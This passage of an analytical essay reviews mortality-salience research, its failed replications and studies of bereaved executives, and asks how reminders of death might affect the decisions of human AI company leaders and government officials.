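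The researchers had two people read what the students had written about death, and none of it mentioned terrorism, war or violence. This weakens the objection that thinking about death in 2003 or 2004 made Americans rally round their president only because it reminded them of terrorism. A student could still have thought of the attacks without writing about them.

Bush's personal style may explain part of the effect. In an earlier experiment with imaginary candidates, a reminder of death increased votes for a charismatic candidate, who offered a grand vision and a part in a noble mission. The Association for Psychological Science reports that this candidate's votes rose by almost 800%, to 31, which implies that the candidate had only three or four votes without the reminder. Votes for a candidate who focused on getting tasks done did not change, and one who emphasised relationships lost votes.

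### Towards the right, or further the way one already leaned?

The students in the Bush experiments were moderately liberal on average. If reminders of death make people defend their own worldview, many of these students should have turned against Bush. Psychologists have offered two main explanations for why they didn't.

According to the conservative-shift account, frightened people of any politics move towards conservatism because its preference for the familiar and trust in strong authority are comforting. Terror management researchers reply that the students moved towards a protective leader who stood for their country, without becoming more conservative. The reminder of death did not change where students placed themselves on a scale from very conservative to very liberal, though Landau and colleagues admitted that a single question might be too crude to detect a change. They also noted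 that approval ratings rose for two Democratic presidents, by 12 points for Franklin Roosevelt after Pearl Harbor and by 13 for John F. Kennedy after the Cuban missile crisis.

Burke, Kosloff and Landau (2013), in *Death Goes to the Polls*, combined the available experiments to compare the worldview-defence and conservative-shift accounts. They estimated an effect of r = .35 for the first and r = .22 for the second, with an overall effect on political attitudes of r = .50. The estimates for the two accounts did not differ reliably, so the analysis supported both and gave no basis for choosing between them.

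Jost and colleagues, who favour the conservative-shift account, criticised how that analysis measured politics. It covered 31 experiments with 3,162 people, but more than half of the experiments judged ideology by a single issue, such as capital punishment or religious martyrdom. Thinking about death may change someone's answer to a question about executions for reasons that have little to do with being left- or right-wing. Support for military force is also a doubtful measure, since anger or hostility to foreigners can produce it. In their own larger review, which excluded single-issue studies, they found a shift about half as large or smaller.

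The disagreement is partly about definitions. Crawford (2017), in *Are Conservatives More Sensitive to Threat than Liberals?*, argues that the answer depends on how one defines both threat and conservatism. A student who comes to want both a stronger army and a larger welfare state has moved right by one definition and left by another. For predicting what an AI leader would do, it would be much more useful to know whether reminders of death strengthen specific attitudes, such as support for military competition, than whether they increase conservatism.

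### The value uppermost in someone's mind

Another explanation for the mixed results is that people have many values, and a reminder of death strengthens whichever one they are thinking about. *Focus theory of normative conduct and terror management theory* reports four studies of this idea. Participants were first prompted to think about a particular norm, or standard of how one ought to behave, and some of them were then reminded of death. After the reminder, those thinking about pacifism became more pacifist, and those thinking about helping became more helpful. One study used the prostitute's bail again. Thinking about conservatism and security led people to set it higher after a reminder of death, while thinking about benevolence counteracted this effect.

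If this is right, the judges in the original experiment may have been harsh because a courtroom file brings law and punishment to mind. It would also explain how thoughts of death could either worsen or calm a conflict, a possibility that the review *Destined to die but not to wage war* (2013) examines. Whoever sets a meeting's agenda would then have much influence over what frightened people in it decide.

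The evidence is poor. Schindler, Hilgard and colleagues (2023), in *Do salient social norms moderate mortality salience effects?*, combined 64 estimates of how far a reminder of death increases the influence of a norm. The average was g = 0.34, a small-to-medium effect. They then corrected for publication bias, which arises when journals publish positive results more often than null ones, and for researchers trying several analyses and reporting the one that worked. The corrected estimates ranged from 0.15 to −0.36, depending on the method. A negative figure would mean that reminders of death make people follow the norm less.

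The methods give estimates that differ too much to establish the true effect, and zero is well within their range. Schindler and colleagues concluded that the idea needs to be tested in large experiments with plans registered in advance. Until someone runs them, the norm account offers a plausible explanation for the conflicting studies but can't reliably predict new results.

### What this would predict about AI companies and governments

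None of these experiments involved people who build or regulate AI. But if their results are roughly right and apply to such people, they lead to some fairly specific predictions.

**Company loyalty.** After a colleague's death or a health scare, a company's leaders and staff would probably think better of people who share its mission, even those at rival companies, and worse of people who reject it, even colleagues. Shared beliefs would probably matter more than a shared employer, because the speaker's affiliation made no difference in the interview study. The experiments on candidates also suggest that staff would become more attached to a chief executive with a grand vision and less attached to one who is good at listening. In that case, a death that affected the whole company could weaken internal resistance to a risky plan even if it didn't change the chief executive's own judgement.

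**National rivalry.** American and Chinese officials who already see AI as a contest between their countries should become keener to win it. The accounts differ on officials who believe in international cooperation. Worldview defence predicts that they would push harder for a treaty, while a conservative shift predicts a move towards military strength. On the norm account, their response would depend on whether their last briefing had been about winning or about shared danger. Tests of these accounts on officials should therefore focus on those who favour cooperation, since worldview defence and a conservative shift both predict that officials who see a contest would become more hawkish.

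A leader should become more hostile to someone who wants to shut the company down, especially with the help of a foreign rival or a hostile government. The students' indifference to the milder critic suggests that a critic who only says the safety tests are sloppy would face less hostility. Eminence should not protect a critic, since the Nobel Prize did not protect the professor. If insults and aggression really are substitutes, a leader who has just insulted a critic in public should be less inclined to sue.

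**Belief in a cure for death.** An AI leader who expects medicine to defeat ageing has a secular version of the religious hope of literal survival, and so might react less to a reminder of death than a colleague who hopes only to be remembered. But the reminder could also strengthen the leader's belief in a cure. In one of the Australian experiments, students who had thought about death reported more belief in divine power. A leader who responded the same way would become more confident that AI will deliver the cure, and might accept more risk because the expected benefit looked larger. Comparing the leader's forecasts before and after a health scare would test this, provided no medical news in between had given them a good reason to change.

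## How well has the laboratory evidence replicated?

The central finding of terror management research has replicated badly. When psychologists repeated the classic essay experiment with large samples, reminders of death made little or no difference to how people judged critics and supporters of their country. The reminders do make death-related words come to mind slightly more easily, but this effect is strongest immediately afterwards, when the theory predicts it should be weak. Reviews of hundreds of older studies are consistent with a small effect on attitudes, but probably not with one as large as researchers used to report.

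### An average of 277 experiments

Supporters of the theory could long cite a 2010 meta-analysis by Burke, Martens and Faucher, which combined 277 experiments and found an average effect of r = .35. Treger and colleagues describe that effect as moderate. Sætrevik and Sjåstad (2022), in *Mortality salience effects fail to replicate in traditional and novel measures*, give the same average as d = 0.82. At that size, a person reminded of death would show more of the predicted response than a person in the control group about 72 times in 100.

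But most of the experiments were small. Sætrevik and Sjåstad calculate that the typical study had about 23 people in each group. With so few people, a difference between two groups reaches statistical significance only if it is at least

2.02 × √(2 / 23) ≈ 0.6 standard deviations.

An average of 0.82 could reflect a strong effect, or a much weaker one inflated by publication bias. Even if reminders of death had no effect, a few studies would show a large difference by chance. If journals published only those few, every published effect would be 0.6 or more, and anyone who averaged them would find a strong effect that did not exist. The simplest way to find out which is true is to run new, much larger experiments and publish the results whatever they are.

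### Many Labs 4

*Many Labs 4* (Klein, Cook and colleagues, 2022), the best-known replication attempt, repeated the first study in a 1994 paper by Greenberg and other founders of the theory. In that study, Americans who had thought about their own death showed a stronger preference than a control group for the writer of a pro-American essay over the writer of an anti-American one.

According to Klein, Vitiello and Ratliff's own summary, the project was designed to test whether replications fail because the people running them lack the original researchers' expertise. They chose this finding because they thought it would probably replicate but might depend on unpublished know-how, so they were not trying to debunk the theory. They recruited 21 American laboratories and randomly assigned about half of them to design the experiment themselves from the published description, without seeking expert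 advice. The others followed a procedure that the organisers had developed through long correspondence with several of the original authors.

Neither group of laboratories found the effect. More than 2,200 people took part, and the main analysis covered 1,550 of them in 17 laboratories. Lakens (2022) reports an average effect of g = 0.07, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.03 to 0.17. With an effect of 0.07, someone reminded of death would defend their worldview more than someone in the control group about 52% of the time, compared with 50% if there were no effect. At the top of the interval, the figure is 55%. Lakens thinks the effect should be a "poster child" for psychological findings that do not replicate.

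The laboratories collected their data between September 2016 and May 2017, around Donald Trump's election, and at least one of the original authors had said they would not run the study then. Students who were upset about the election may not have found it comforting to praise America. Klein and colleagues accept that the effect might appear only in some political climates. This is a fair defence of the 1994 result, but it makes the theory less useful for predicting how people will behave in new situations.

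### Which participants should count?

Three supporters of the theory, Chatard, Hirschberger and Pyszczynski, raised a more technical objection in 2020. According to Hoogeveen, Berkhout and colleagues, in *Improving Statistical Analysis in Team Science*, they pointed out that the organisers' preregistered plan had called for at least 40 people in each group, or 80 per laboratory. The organisers' main analysis included laboratories with as few as 61 people. When Chatard and his co-authors kept only laboratories that met the planned minimum, they found a significant effect in the predicted direction.

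The two sides also differed over which participants to include. The original authors had advised that the effect might occur only among white, American-born participants, or only among those who also identified strongly with American culture. This restriction has some justification, because a person who feels no attachment to the United States has no reason to defend it when frightened.

Hoogeveen and colleagues reanalysed the data using Bayes factors, which measure how many times better one hypothesis predicts the data than another. They compared the hypothesis of no effect with the hypothesis that every laboratory had the same positive effect. They repeated the comparison for the organisers' selection of data, Chatard's, and their own, which kept every laboratory.

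| Data included | Labs | Participants | Estimated effect | Odds from the data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Organisers' main analysis | 17 | 1,544 | 0.02 | 5.4 to 1 for no effect |
| Chatard's choice, all participants | 7 | 699 | 0.08 | 2.2 to 1 for no effect |
| Chatard's choice, white and US-born | 7 | 378 | 0.14 | About even |
| Chatard's choice, also strongly American | 7 | 225 | 0.18 | 1.3 to 1 for an effect |
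| All labs, all participants | 21 | 2,211 | 0.01 | 10.3 to 1 for no effect |
| All labs, white and US-born | 16 | 983 | −0.04 | 14 to 1 for no effect |
| All labs, also strongly American | 9 | 272 | 0.05 | 2.8 to 1 for no effect |

Chatard's estimates get larger as the criteria get stricter, as the theory predicts. But the strictest version discards about 90% of the participants, leaving too few to support a conclusion. When Hoogeveen and colleagues applied the same restrictions to every laboratory, the pattern disappeared. Of 45 defensible ways of choosing the data, only two gave results that favoured an effect, by 1.5 to 1 and 1.7 to 1.

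Many Labs 4 therefore can't rule out an effect among strongly patriotic white Americans in studies run with expert guidance. But we could infer very little from such a narrow effect about an immigrant founder or a Chinese official.

### Other failed replications

Sætrevik and Sjåstad avoided several of these complications by running two preregistered experiments. In 2015, they tested 101 psychology students in soundproofed booths in Norway. Students wrote about death or toothache and later rated essays for and against Norway on a nine-point scale. Those who had written about death preferred the pro-Norway essay by 2.3 points on average, and the others by 2.4. The researchers also wrote essays about how Norway should respond to terrorism, one of which defended democratic rights. If reminders of death strengthen cherished values, they should have increased Norwegians' preference for that essay,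 but they made no reliable difference.

The second experiment, in July 2019, had 784 American participants online. They preferred a pro-American essay by 1.15 points after writing about death and by 1.17 after writing about toothache. The margin of error is about 0.14 standard deviations, so the experiment could easily have detected an effect a third the size of the old average. The researchers read every answer and found that 98% of participants had written something relevant, so it is unlikely that people had ignored the instructions. Death reminders also did not make conservatives and liberals respond differently. The results therefore support neither worldview defence nor a shift towards conservatism.

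The one significant difference was the opposite of what the researchers predicted. Participants said how they would divide a million-dollar lottery prize, and the researchers expected those who had thought about death to give more to friends and charities, as a way of being remembered. They gave 12.7%, compared with 14.8% in the toothache group. Sætrevik and Sjåstad warn against counting a result that nobody predicted as evidence for the theory, though supporters could explain it, perhaps by saying that frightened people hold on to their resources.

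Treger and colleagues ran five studies to extend the standard effect rather than replicate it, for example by testing whether people also defend their worldview after thinking about losing all their relationships or about the end of the world. The end-of-the-world test would have been useful for understanding how AI leaders respond to talk of human extinction. But even the ordinary reminder of death did not work, and combining all five studies still showed no effect that differed reliably from zero. The researchers had not registered their plans in advance, and they suggest that online recruitment or cultural change may be partly responsible for the results. They also say they do not mean to challenge the theory, so hostility towards it is an unlikely explanation.

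Experiments on topics other than patriotism have also failed to replicate. In *Are we truly special and unique?*, Rodríguez-Ferreiro, Barberia and colleagues (2019) repeated an experiment in which thinking about death had made people prefer an essay describing humans as distinct from animals. With 128 volunteers, they found no evidence of the effect. Other researchers also had trouble replicating the experiments on patience and childhood wealth.

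It is more likely that the standard reminder has little effect on how people judge these essays than that a different problem hid a strong effect in each failed replication. Each failure has a possible explanation, such as an election or an online sample. But the Norwegian students did not take part online or vote in an American presidential election, and half the laboratories in Many Labs 4 had expert advice.

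### How to look for missing studies

New experiments can test only a few of the theory's predictions. To judge the rest, statisticians check published studies for signs of publication bias. Two of their methods, p-curve and z-curve, use the strength of the evidence instead of the size of the effects.

A p-value is the probability of getting a result at least as extreme as the observed one if there is no real effect. An analyst using p-curve discards p-values above the usual threshold of .05 and looks at how the rest are distributed.

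If there is no real effect, every p-value is equally likely, so a fifth of the significant results should fall between .04 and .05 and another fifth below .01. If the effect is real, more of them should be very small. How much more depends on a study's power, which is its chance of getting a significant result when the effect exists. For a standard two-sided test, one can work out the expected shares:

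| Power of the studies | Significant results with p below .01 | Significant results with p from .04 to .05 |
|---|---|---|
| No real effect | 20% | 20% |
| 25% | 39% | 12% |
| 80% | 74% | 3% |

The analyst compares the published p-values with these patterns and finds the level of statistical power whose pattern fits best. Unpublished null results do not distort the estimate, because p-curve uses only significant results. The estimate can be wrong if researchers tried several analyses until one gave a significant result, or if power differs a lot between studies.

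Z-curve allows for such differences. The analyst converts each p-value to a z-score, so that p = .05 becomes z = 1.96 and stronger evidence gives a higher score. A chart of the scores would pass smoothly through 1.96 if researchers published everything, but it drops sharply just below 1.96 if they left out non-significant results. To estimate how many of these results are missing, the analyst fits a mixture of curves to the significant scores and extends it below 1.96. Bartoš and Schimmack (2025), in *Z-Curve Plot*, recommend drawing the predicted scores over the observed ones so readers can see where a model fits badly.

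This procedure produces two estimates. The expected replication rate is the chance that a published significant result would be significant again in an exact repeat. The expected discovery rate is the share of all studies, including unpublished ones, that should have come out significant. In *Is Terror Management Theory Immortal?* (Replication Index, 2022), Ulrich Schimmack, a psychologist who helped develop z-curve, applied it to 4,014 results from terror management research. Journals had reported 72% of them as significant, but the expected discovery rate was only 14%. The scores also peaked at the threshold for significance, which is hard to explain without selective reporting.

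### What more than 600 studies add up to

Chen, Benjamin, Guo, Lai and Heine applied these and other methods in *Managing the terror of publication bias*, the most thorough review so far. They used between 643 and 825 studies, depending on the method. A simple average showed a robust effect, but the corrected estimates varied widely.

| Method | How it works | Result |
|---|---|---|
| PET | Draws a line through effects and their margins of error, and extends it to a perfectly precise study | g = −0.11 (−0.20 to −0.02) |
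| PEESE | Does the same with a curve instead of a straight line | g = 0.25 (0.20 to 0.30) |
| Selection model | Estimates how often non-significant results go unpublished, and adjusts for them | g = 0.36 |
| WAAP-WLS | Gives priority to studies large enough to have adequate power | A significant positive effect |
| P-curve | Uses the spread of significant p-values | 25% power (21% to 29%) |
| Z-curve | Uses the spread of significant z-scores | 19% replication rate (13% to 26%), 8% discovery rate (5% to 17%) |

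These figures appear in two posts by Schimmack, Replication Index's *R.I.P Terror Management* and Replication Index's *Assumption Checking Prevents Assumption Hacking in Multiverse Meta-Analyses*.

Analysts conventionally use PEESE only if PET first finds a positive effect. PET did not, so they would use its negative estimate. That would mean thinking about death makes people defend their worldview slightly less, which is hard to believe. PET works poorly when true effects vary a lot between studies, and Chen's team got a positive estimate when they removed the largest tenth of the effects.

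The selection model has the opposite problem. It estimated an average effect of 0.36, with true effects ranging from about −1.05 to 1.77. Some experiments would then have to produce very strong effects opposite to the theory's predictions, but Schimmack points out that fewer than 1% of the results in the data are significant in the negative direction.

Chen and colleagues concluded that at least some of the studies found real effects, but that effects varied greatly, most studies were too small, and many individual findings may be spurious. They recommended that future replications strictly follow expert guidance and use about 200 people per group instead of the average of around 28. They suggested assuming a true effect of r = .18 (d = 0.37). A study with 28 people per group would detect an effect of that size only about a quarter of the time, while one with 200 per group would detect it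 about 95% of the time.

For ratings of patriotic essays, even r = .18 (a standardized mean difference of about 0.37) now looks too high. The upper limit of the confidence interval in Many Labs 4 is 0.17, less than half that difference. Sætrevik and Sjåstad's online experiment, with almost 400 people in each group, also suggests an effect well below 0.37. Effects on other outcomes may be larger, but an average over the whole literature can't show which ones.

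### Is there any credible evidence left?

Schimmack reached a harsher conclusion from the same review. Using his own version of z-curve, he estimated an expected discovery rate of 11%, with an interval from 5% to 21%. A formula by the statistician Soric turns this into the largest possible share of false positives among the significant results:

(1 / 0.11 − 1) × (0.05 / 0.95) ≈ 0.43.

If the true discovery rate is 5%, the bottom of the interval, the formula gives 100%. Every published finding could then be a false positive, because chance alone would make 5% of studies significant. Schimmack concluded that the more than 800 significant results provide no credible evidence for any of the hypotheses tested.

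This claim is stronger than his results support. His z-curve analysis can't rule out the worst case, but its central estimate implies that at least 57% of the significant findings reflect some real effect. He also found that the data fit a model in which every study had about 12% power, apart from 15 with extremely strong evidence. In that model, the low-powered studies tested real effects, but their samples were much too small to detect them reliably. Chen and colleagues had also argued that averages mean little for such a varied literature, because they may be "akin to calculating an average of both real effects and false ones". Schimmack replied that, apart from the same 15 studies, he found no evidence of much variation.

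Those 15 results are too strong to be due to chance or selective reporting. The experiment on support for George W. Bush, with a d of about 2.2, would be in the same range. The 15 results could be genuine effects that researchers should pursue, but Schimmack notes that calculation errors and fraud can also produce such results, so only repeating the experiments would settle the question.

He also doubted that the recommended 400 participants would be enough, but his calculation understates the power of large studies. Published studies with up to 50 people had an average z-score of 2.45, and those with 400 to 1,000 had 2.87. He added the difference of 0.42 to 0.79, his estimate for the average study before selection, and got 1.21, well short of the 1.96 needed for significance. The 0.42, though, is a difference between averages after selection. Published significant scores cannot fall below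 1.96, so even very weak studies will average more than 2, and a small gap between published averages can correspond to a much larger gap before selection. Allowing for this puts the large studies at about 2.2 and their power at around 60%, if they all had similar power. That would correspond to a true effect of roughly d = 0.2.

In his later post, Schimmack gave a more useful explanation for the conflict between methods. Chen and colleagues had used two sets of data, one of effect sizes gathered in the usual way for a meta-analysis and one of the statistical tests of each study's main hypothesis. When he applied several methods to the same set, they mostly agreed. Using z-curve, he estimated that studies with positive results had an average effect of d = 0.42 in the effect-size data but only 0.24 in the main tests, with an interval from 0.00 to 0.28. The main tests are the better guide to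 whether the theory's predictions succeeded, because researchers based their claims on them. An effect between zero and about 0.2 would be consistent with most of this evidence, including the failed replications.

### Death thoughts without a delay

The essay experiments may fail because the writing exercise doesn't make people think about death. Rife and colleagues tested this with 3,447 students at 22 laboratories in 11 countries. The students wrote about either their own death or dental pain. Half then went straight to a word puzzle, while the others first read an article about a renovated hotel and answered questions on it.

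In the original version of the puzzle, students rearranged letters into words. In the more common version, they completed 25 word fragments, six of which could become words about death. For example, COFF followed by two blanks could be "coffee" or "coffin". Researchers count the death-related answers to measure death-thought accessibility.

The writing exercise worked, but only slightly. On the fragments, students who had written about death gave 0.17 more death-related answers on average (95% confidence interval 0.06 to 0.29), or about one extra word for every six people. With the letters, the difference was 0.06 words. In the comparison that copied the 2012 experiment exactly, it was 0.08 words, less than a quarter of the original 0.36.

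Rife and colleagues ran the study over about a year from spring 2020, during the COVID-19 pandemic, which they think may have made the effects larger than normal. The pandemic could also have made them smaller, because if the news already had everyone thinking about death, the dental-pain group would have given more death-related answers too.

The timing is a bigger problem for terror management theory than the size. The theory's two stages of defence imply that death-related words should be hard to think of at first, while people are pushing the thought of death away, and easier a few minutes later, when they can no longer keep doing so. Psychologists call this suppression and rebound. Students who had read about the hotel should therefore have given more death-related words than those who had not, but they gave fewer, on average by 0.20 words in the fragment task and 0.11 in the letter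 task.

This looks much more like ordinary priming, in which thinking about any subject briefly makes related words easier to produce. Someone who has just written about dogs, for example, will think of "leash" more readily. To support a theory of terror, researchers would have to show that thinking about death has effects that thinking about other subjects does not.

Rife and colleagues acknowledge contrary evidence from a 2015 meta-analysis, in which longer delays went with more death-related thoughts. A preprint with nearly the same title as Chen's review, *Managing the terror of publication bias*, also analysed 860 published studies and estimated higher statistical power for those that used several delays. But those studies may differ from the rest in many other ways, such as the researchers' experience. Rife's team assigned the delay at random, so their study is the better test of how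 delay affects thoughts of death. They did not measure worldview defence, which might respond to delay differently.

If thoughts of death do fade, the failed replications may have measured attitudes too late. Sætrevik and Sjåstad's online participants filled in a 20-question mood survey before rating anything, because about half of earlier studies had done the same. Rife and colleagues suggest repeating the classic experiments without a delay. A positive result would support the link between thoughts of death and ideology, but not the theory's explanation of it.

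They also suggest that a fifth of a word may be too little to change anyone's attitudes. In that case, thoughts of death could still affect people as the theory predicts, even if the writing exercise is too weak to show it. A cancer diagnosis or a parent's funeral brings death to mind far more forcefully and for much longer. The failed replications don't rule out that such events change people's judgement, but supporters of the theory can no longer cite the laboratory studies as strong evidence that they do.

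### What this means for AI leaders

The failed replications most weaken the predictions about loyalty and rivalry. The predictions that a reminder of death would turn a company's staff against its critics, or make officials keener to beat China, depend on worldview defence, which the large replications tested by measuring how people rated critics and supporters of their country. There is now very little experimental support for the claim that a passing thought of death would make an executive noticeably more hostile to a critic.

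No one has tested the evidence on risk on the scale of Many Labs 4. The driving studies were larger than most, but the effect appeared only among soldiers who cared about driving. By the preprint's estimate, studies that test whether an effect depends on something else have lower power than studies that test an effect across everyone. The prediction that a health scare would push Anna towards speed and Ben towards caution depends on an effect that differs between people, so it needs a large replication before anyone relies on it.

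None of these experiments tests whether lasting death anxiety affects decisions. Researchers randomly assign people to write about death or toothache, so both groups should contain about the same number of people with a lasting fear of death. Any effect of that fear on risk-taking would appear in both groups and cancel out in the comparison. To detect it, researchers would have to measure the fear and see whether it predicts decisions among otherwise similar people. An intense fear of death could be affecting an AI leader's decisions even if another reminder of death would not change them.

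Calculated self-interest is even further from what the experiments measured. Rating an essay could not help participants live longer, so they had no reason of that kind to change their answers. A leader who wants AI to arrive before they die may have worked out the dates years ago and doesn't need an experimenter to remind them of death. Their preference would be the same whether or not such reminders make people more patriotic.

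## How do executives and investors change after a death close to them?

Executives and fund managers who lose a parent or a colleague tend to become more cautious with money. They buy fewer companies, invest less, and stay closer to what their competitors do. This evidence comes from real decisions, often involving millions of dollars. A parent's death is also a far stronger reminder of mortality than a writing exercise. But the main studies did not measure how afraid anyone was, and grief or new priorities could explain most of the results equally well.

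### Deaths as natural experiments

Comparing bold executives with careful ones reveals little about what made them that way, because companies choose their leaders. A board that wants large acquisitions, for example, will probably hire someone who likes making them. Researchers can't randomly choose which executives lose someone close to them, so they look for natural experiments, which are events that affect some people and not others for reasons unrelated to the decisions under study.

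*Good and Bad CEOs* (2026) applies this reasoning to the deaths of chief executives, and identifies 449 at listed American companies between 1980 and 2012. Boards decide most changes of chief executive, but not these, which fall mostly at random across companies. Only 152 of the deaths were sudden. The other 297 followed some sign of illness, so the company could have started changing its plans beforehand. Researchers studying how executives react to mortality need the executive to survive, so they use the deaths of parents and colleagues, many of which are also expected.

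The usual method is called difference-in-differences. Liu, Sulaeman and colleagues (2023), in *Life is Too Short?*, used it to study American mutual funds whose managers had lost a parent. One of their measures was tracking error, which is how much a fund's daily returns stray from the average of similar funds. At the bereaved managers' funds, it fell from 5.98% a few months before the death to 5.26% in the months after it. At matched funds without a bereaved manager, it went from 5.66% to 5.64%. The effect of the death is the first change minus the second:

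(5.26 − 5.98) − (5.64 − 5.66) = −0.70 percentage points.

The subtraction removes anything that affected all funds, such as a calmer stock market. The remaining difference is the effect of the death only if the two groups would otherwise have changed by the same amount. Nobody can observe that directly, but researchers can check whether the groups followed similar trends before the death. Liu and colleagues found no sign that those trends differed.

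### After a parent's death

Liu and colleagues searched public records for the parents of fund managers and chief executives. They found 161 parental deaths affecting 304 funds between 1999 and 2013, and 317 parental deaths affecting 295 large listed companies between 1994 and 2014. They matched each fund with another of similar type and size whose manager was a similar age, and each company with another of similar industry and size whose chief executive was a similar age.

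| Measure | Bereaved managers, before and after | Matched managers, before and after | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tracking error, 2 to 12 months after the death | 5.98% to 5.26% | 5.66% to 5.64% | −0.69 points |
| Active share, two to three quarters after | 81.5% to 80.5% | 81.7% to 82.1% | −1.43 points |
| Capital spending as a share of assets, next year | 6.7% to 5.8% | 6.2% to 6.3% | −1.05 points |
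| The same, third year | 6.8% to 5.2% | 5.4% to 5.3% | −1.45 points |
| Acquisitions per year, next year | 0.49 to 0.32 | 0.39 to 0.43 | −0.20 |
| The same, third year | 0.45 to 0.24 | 0.38 to 0.42 | −0.26 |

Bereaved fund managers made their holdings more like those of similar funds and moved money from smaller companies into larger ones. Bereaved chief executives went from about one acquisition every two years to one every three, while the rate rose slightly among chief executives who weren't bereaved.

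This caution seems to have lowered returns. Over 15 months, the funds fell about 3.5 percentage points further behind matched funds, after adjusting for market movements. The companies' return on assets fell by 1.4 percentage points relative to matched companies in the year of the death.

The fall in capital spending after three years is weaker evidence than it looks. Only 144 of the original 309 cases still had data by then. Those companies had started out investing more than the companies they were matched with and ended up almost level, so they may have just returned to normal. The fall in acquisitions is harder to explain this way, because the bereaved executives went from buying slightly more than their counterparts to buying much less.

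Several results are also barely statistically significant. The fall in return on assets has a t-statistic (the effect divided by its margin of uncertainty) of 1.96, the usual threshold, and those for spending and acquisitions are mostly between 1.6 and 2.5. A cluster of results just above the threshold was one reason to doubt the laboratory literature. But Liu and colleagues also reported the years when they found no significant change, and several measures moved in the same direction in two separate groups of managers. They also cite Kettlewell's survey of almost 5,000 Australians, in which people became more averse to risk after a death in the family.

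The effects were larger after unexpected deaths. Liu and colleagues found a clear enough cause in obituaries to classify only 60 of the chief executives' losses, 16 of them as unexpected. They therefore also used the parent's age, treating relatively early deaths as less expected, and again found larger effects for the less expected deaths. Active share also fell about 2.5 points more at funds with a single manager than at funds run by a team, presumably because on a team, colleagues who had not lost anyone helped make the decisions.

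Losing a parent in childhood may have a similar effect decades later. Limbach, Rau and Schürmann (2020), in *Till Death (or Divorce) Do Us Part*, found that fund managers who had experienced a parent's death or their parents' divorce in childhood took less risk as adults. They tracked their benchmarks more closely and held fewer "lottery stocks", which offer a small chance of a very large gain. Because the researchers counted divorce as well as death, the cause may be the loss of a stable family more than an awareness of mortality.

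### After a colleague's death

A chief executive usually grieves less for a company director than for a parent, but the director is more likely to have had a job and life like the chief executive's own. The chief executive may therefore think, in the words of one paper's title, "that could have been me".

Shi, Hoskisson and Zhang (2017), in *Independent director death and CEO acquisitiveness*, found that chief executives made fewer acquisitions, especially large ones, after the death of an independent director, a board member who doesn't work for the company. According to a Rice University release, *Death of an independent director leads CEOs to make fewer acquisitions* (2016), the researchers examined nearly 300 deaths at large American companies between 2002 and 2012 and found that companies that had lost a director made nearly 4% fewer acquisitions than companies that had not. The value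 of their acquisitions was also 18% lower. The effect was stronger when the death was sudden.

A 4% reduction is small, equivalent to a chief executive making 24 acquisitions instead of 25. In Liu and colleagues' data, losing a parent reduced acquisitions the following year by about 40% of the earlier rate. The comparison is rough because the two papers used different companies and methods, but the difference fits grief at least as well as fear. If executives were mainly afraid that they could be next, one might expect the death of someone in a similar position to reduce their acquisitions by more than 4%.

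In *That Could Have Been Me*, Chen, Crossland and Huang (2019) expected that after a director died, chief executives would first pull back from work and then look for ways to help other people. To test this, they used ratings of corporate social responsibility, which count a company's good practices in six areas, including its treatment of employees and the environment. They started with 330 deaths and found closely matching companies for 89, based on company size, profitability, board size, and the ages of the directors and chief executive.

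Over the next four years, the companies that had lost a director gained 0.37 more points than their matches, or about one extra good practice for every three companies. This is 57% of the average rating, a large share only because the average was about 0.65. The two groups had followed similar trends beforehand, and a looser match that included 223 deaths gave a similar result. The increase was larger when the director had joined during the chief executive's tenure, and also when the death was sudden, although only 12 of the 89 deaths were sudden.

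Chief executives seem to have changed personally as well. They took on more seats on the boards of charities, schools and other nonprofits, about one extra seat for every 15 executives. Ratings also rose at other companies where they served as outside directors. According to Human Resources Online, an early version of the paper also found that their own companies' assets grew more slowly and that they gave up seats on other listed companies' boards. Slower expansion and more charitable work fit both Chen's findings and Shi's. But the two teams studied deaths of American directors in overlapping years, so some of the same deaths may appear in both papers, and we should not treat the papers as fully independent evidence.

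Most of the improvement came in employee relations, diversity and product quality, which Chen and colleagues classify as helping the company's in-group. The improvement in community relations, human rights and the environment was smaller and could be due to chance, though the difference between the two sets of ratings was also uncertain (p = .066). The classification is debatable too, since product quality mostly benefits customers. If the pattern is real, a bereaved AI leader might treat employees better without becoming more careful about risks to the public.

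The COVID-19 pandemic reminded every executive of death at once. Bauer College of Business' *Shaping CEOs' Responses* (2021) describes a study of 356 chief executives of S&P 500 companies between March 11 and May 31, 2020. The researchers linked the number of new deaths to how executives spoke on earnings calls and to their companies' donations to communities. They thought that reminders of death could make executives either defensive or more concerned with other people, and saw the donations as grounds for hope. But the pandemic affected every company, so the study lacked the unaffected comparison group that a natural experiment needs. Rising deaths also increased the need for donations, so companies may have given more regardless of how their executives felt about dying.

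### When the executive is the one who is ill

A serious illness should be the strongest reminder of death, but it also changes many other things. In *Reductions in CEO Career Horizons and Corporate Policies*, Aktas, Boone and colleagues (2019) searched news reports for chief executives who had become seriously ill, or who had a close relative who became seriously ill or died. They found 60 usable cases between 1992 and 2015. Compared with matched companies, these executives' companies cut research and development by 0.75% of total assets, from an average of 6.5%. They cut capital spending by 1.84% of assets, more than half the average of 3.1%. They also paid more cash to shareholders.

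Aktas and colleagues attribute the cuts to shorter careers and don't mention fear. The executives left their jobs sooner than others, and someone who expects to leave soon has less reason to start a project that takes ten years to pay off. Surprisingly, the companies' profits and share prices improved, which suggests that the cuts removed waste. Liu and colleagues found the opposite, even though both studies included executives who had lost a parent. With 60 cases of several kinds, it is hard to tell whether illness and bereavement have different effects or one of the results is a fluke.

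The sample is also likely to be unrepresentative. It leaves out executives whose illness never became public, and Aktas and colleagues had to exclude 16 who were replaced within a year and may have been among the worst affected. American law doesn't require chief executives to disclose an illness while they can still do their job. Sergio Marchionne, who ran the carmaker Fiat Chrysler, received treatment for cancer for more than a year, and the company learned the details only after he died in 2018. So an outside investigator could easily miss the event that changed an AI leader's mind.

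Some evidence comes from people outside large companies. *Cancer diagnosis and business investment* (2025) used a survey of older Americans and found that those with a history of cancer were less likely to own business assets and more likely to sell the ones they had. This may reflect caution, or it may only reflect medical bills or owners being too tired to run a business.

Even a birthday may have a similar effect. *How milestone birthdays can derail CEO focus—and harm company performance* (Kramer, 2024) reports that companies invested less in research and equipment, and performed worse, when their American chief executives were 39, 49 or 59. Kramer thinks that executives who are about to start a new decade of life spend more time reflecting on their lives and less on their work. Turning 50 can make someone think about death, but also about their marriage or whether they still like their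 job.

### Childhood disasters

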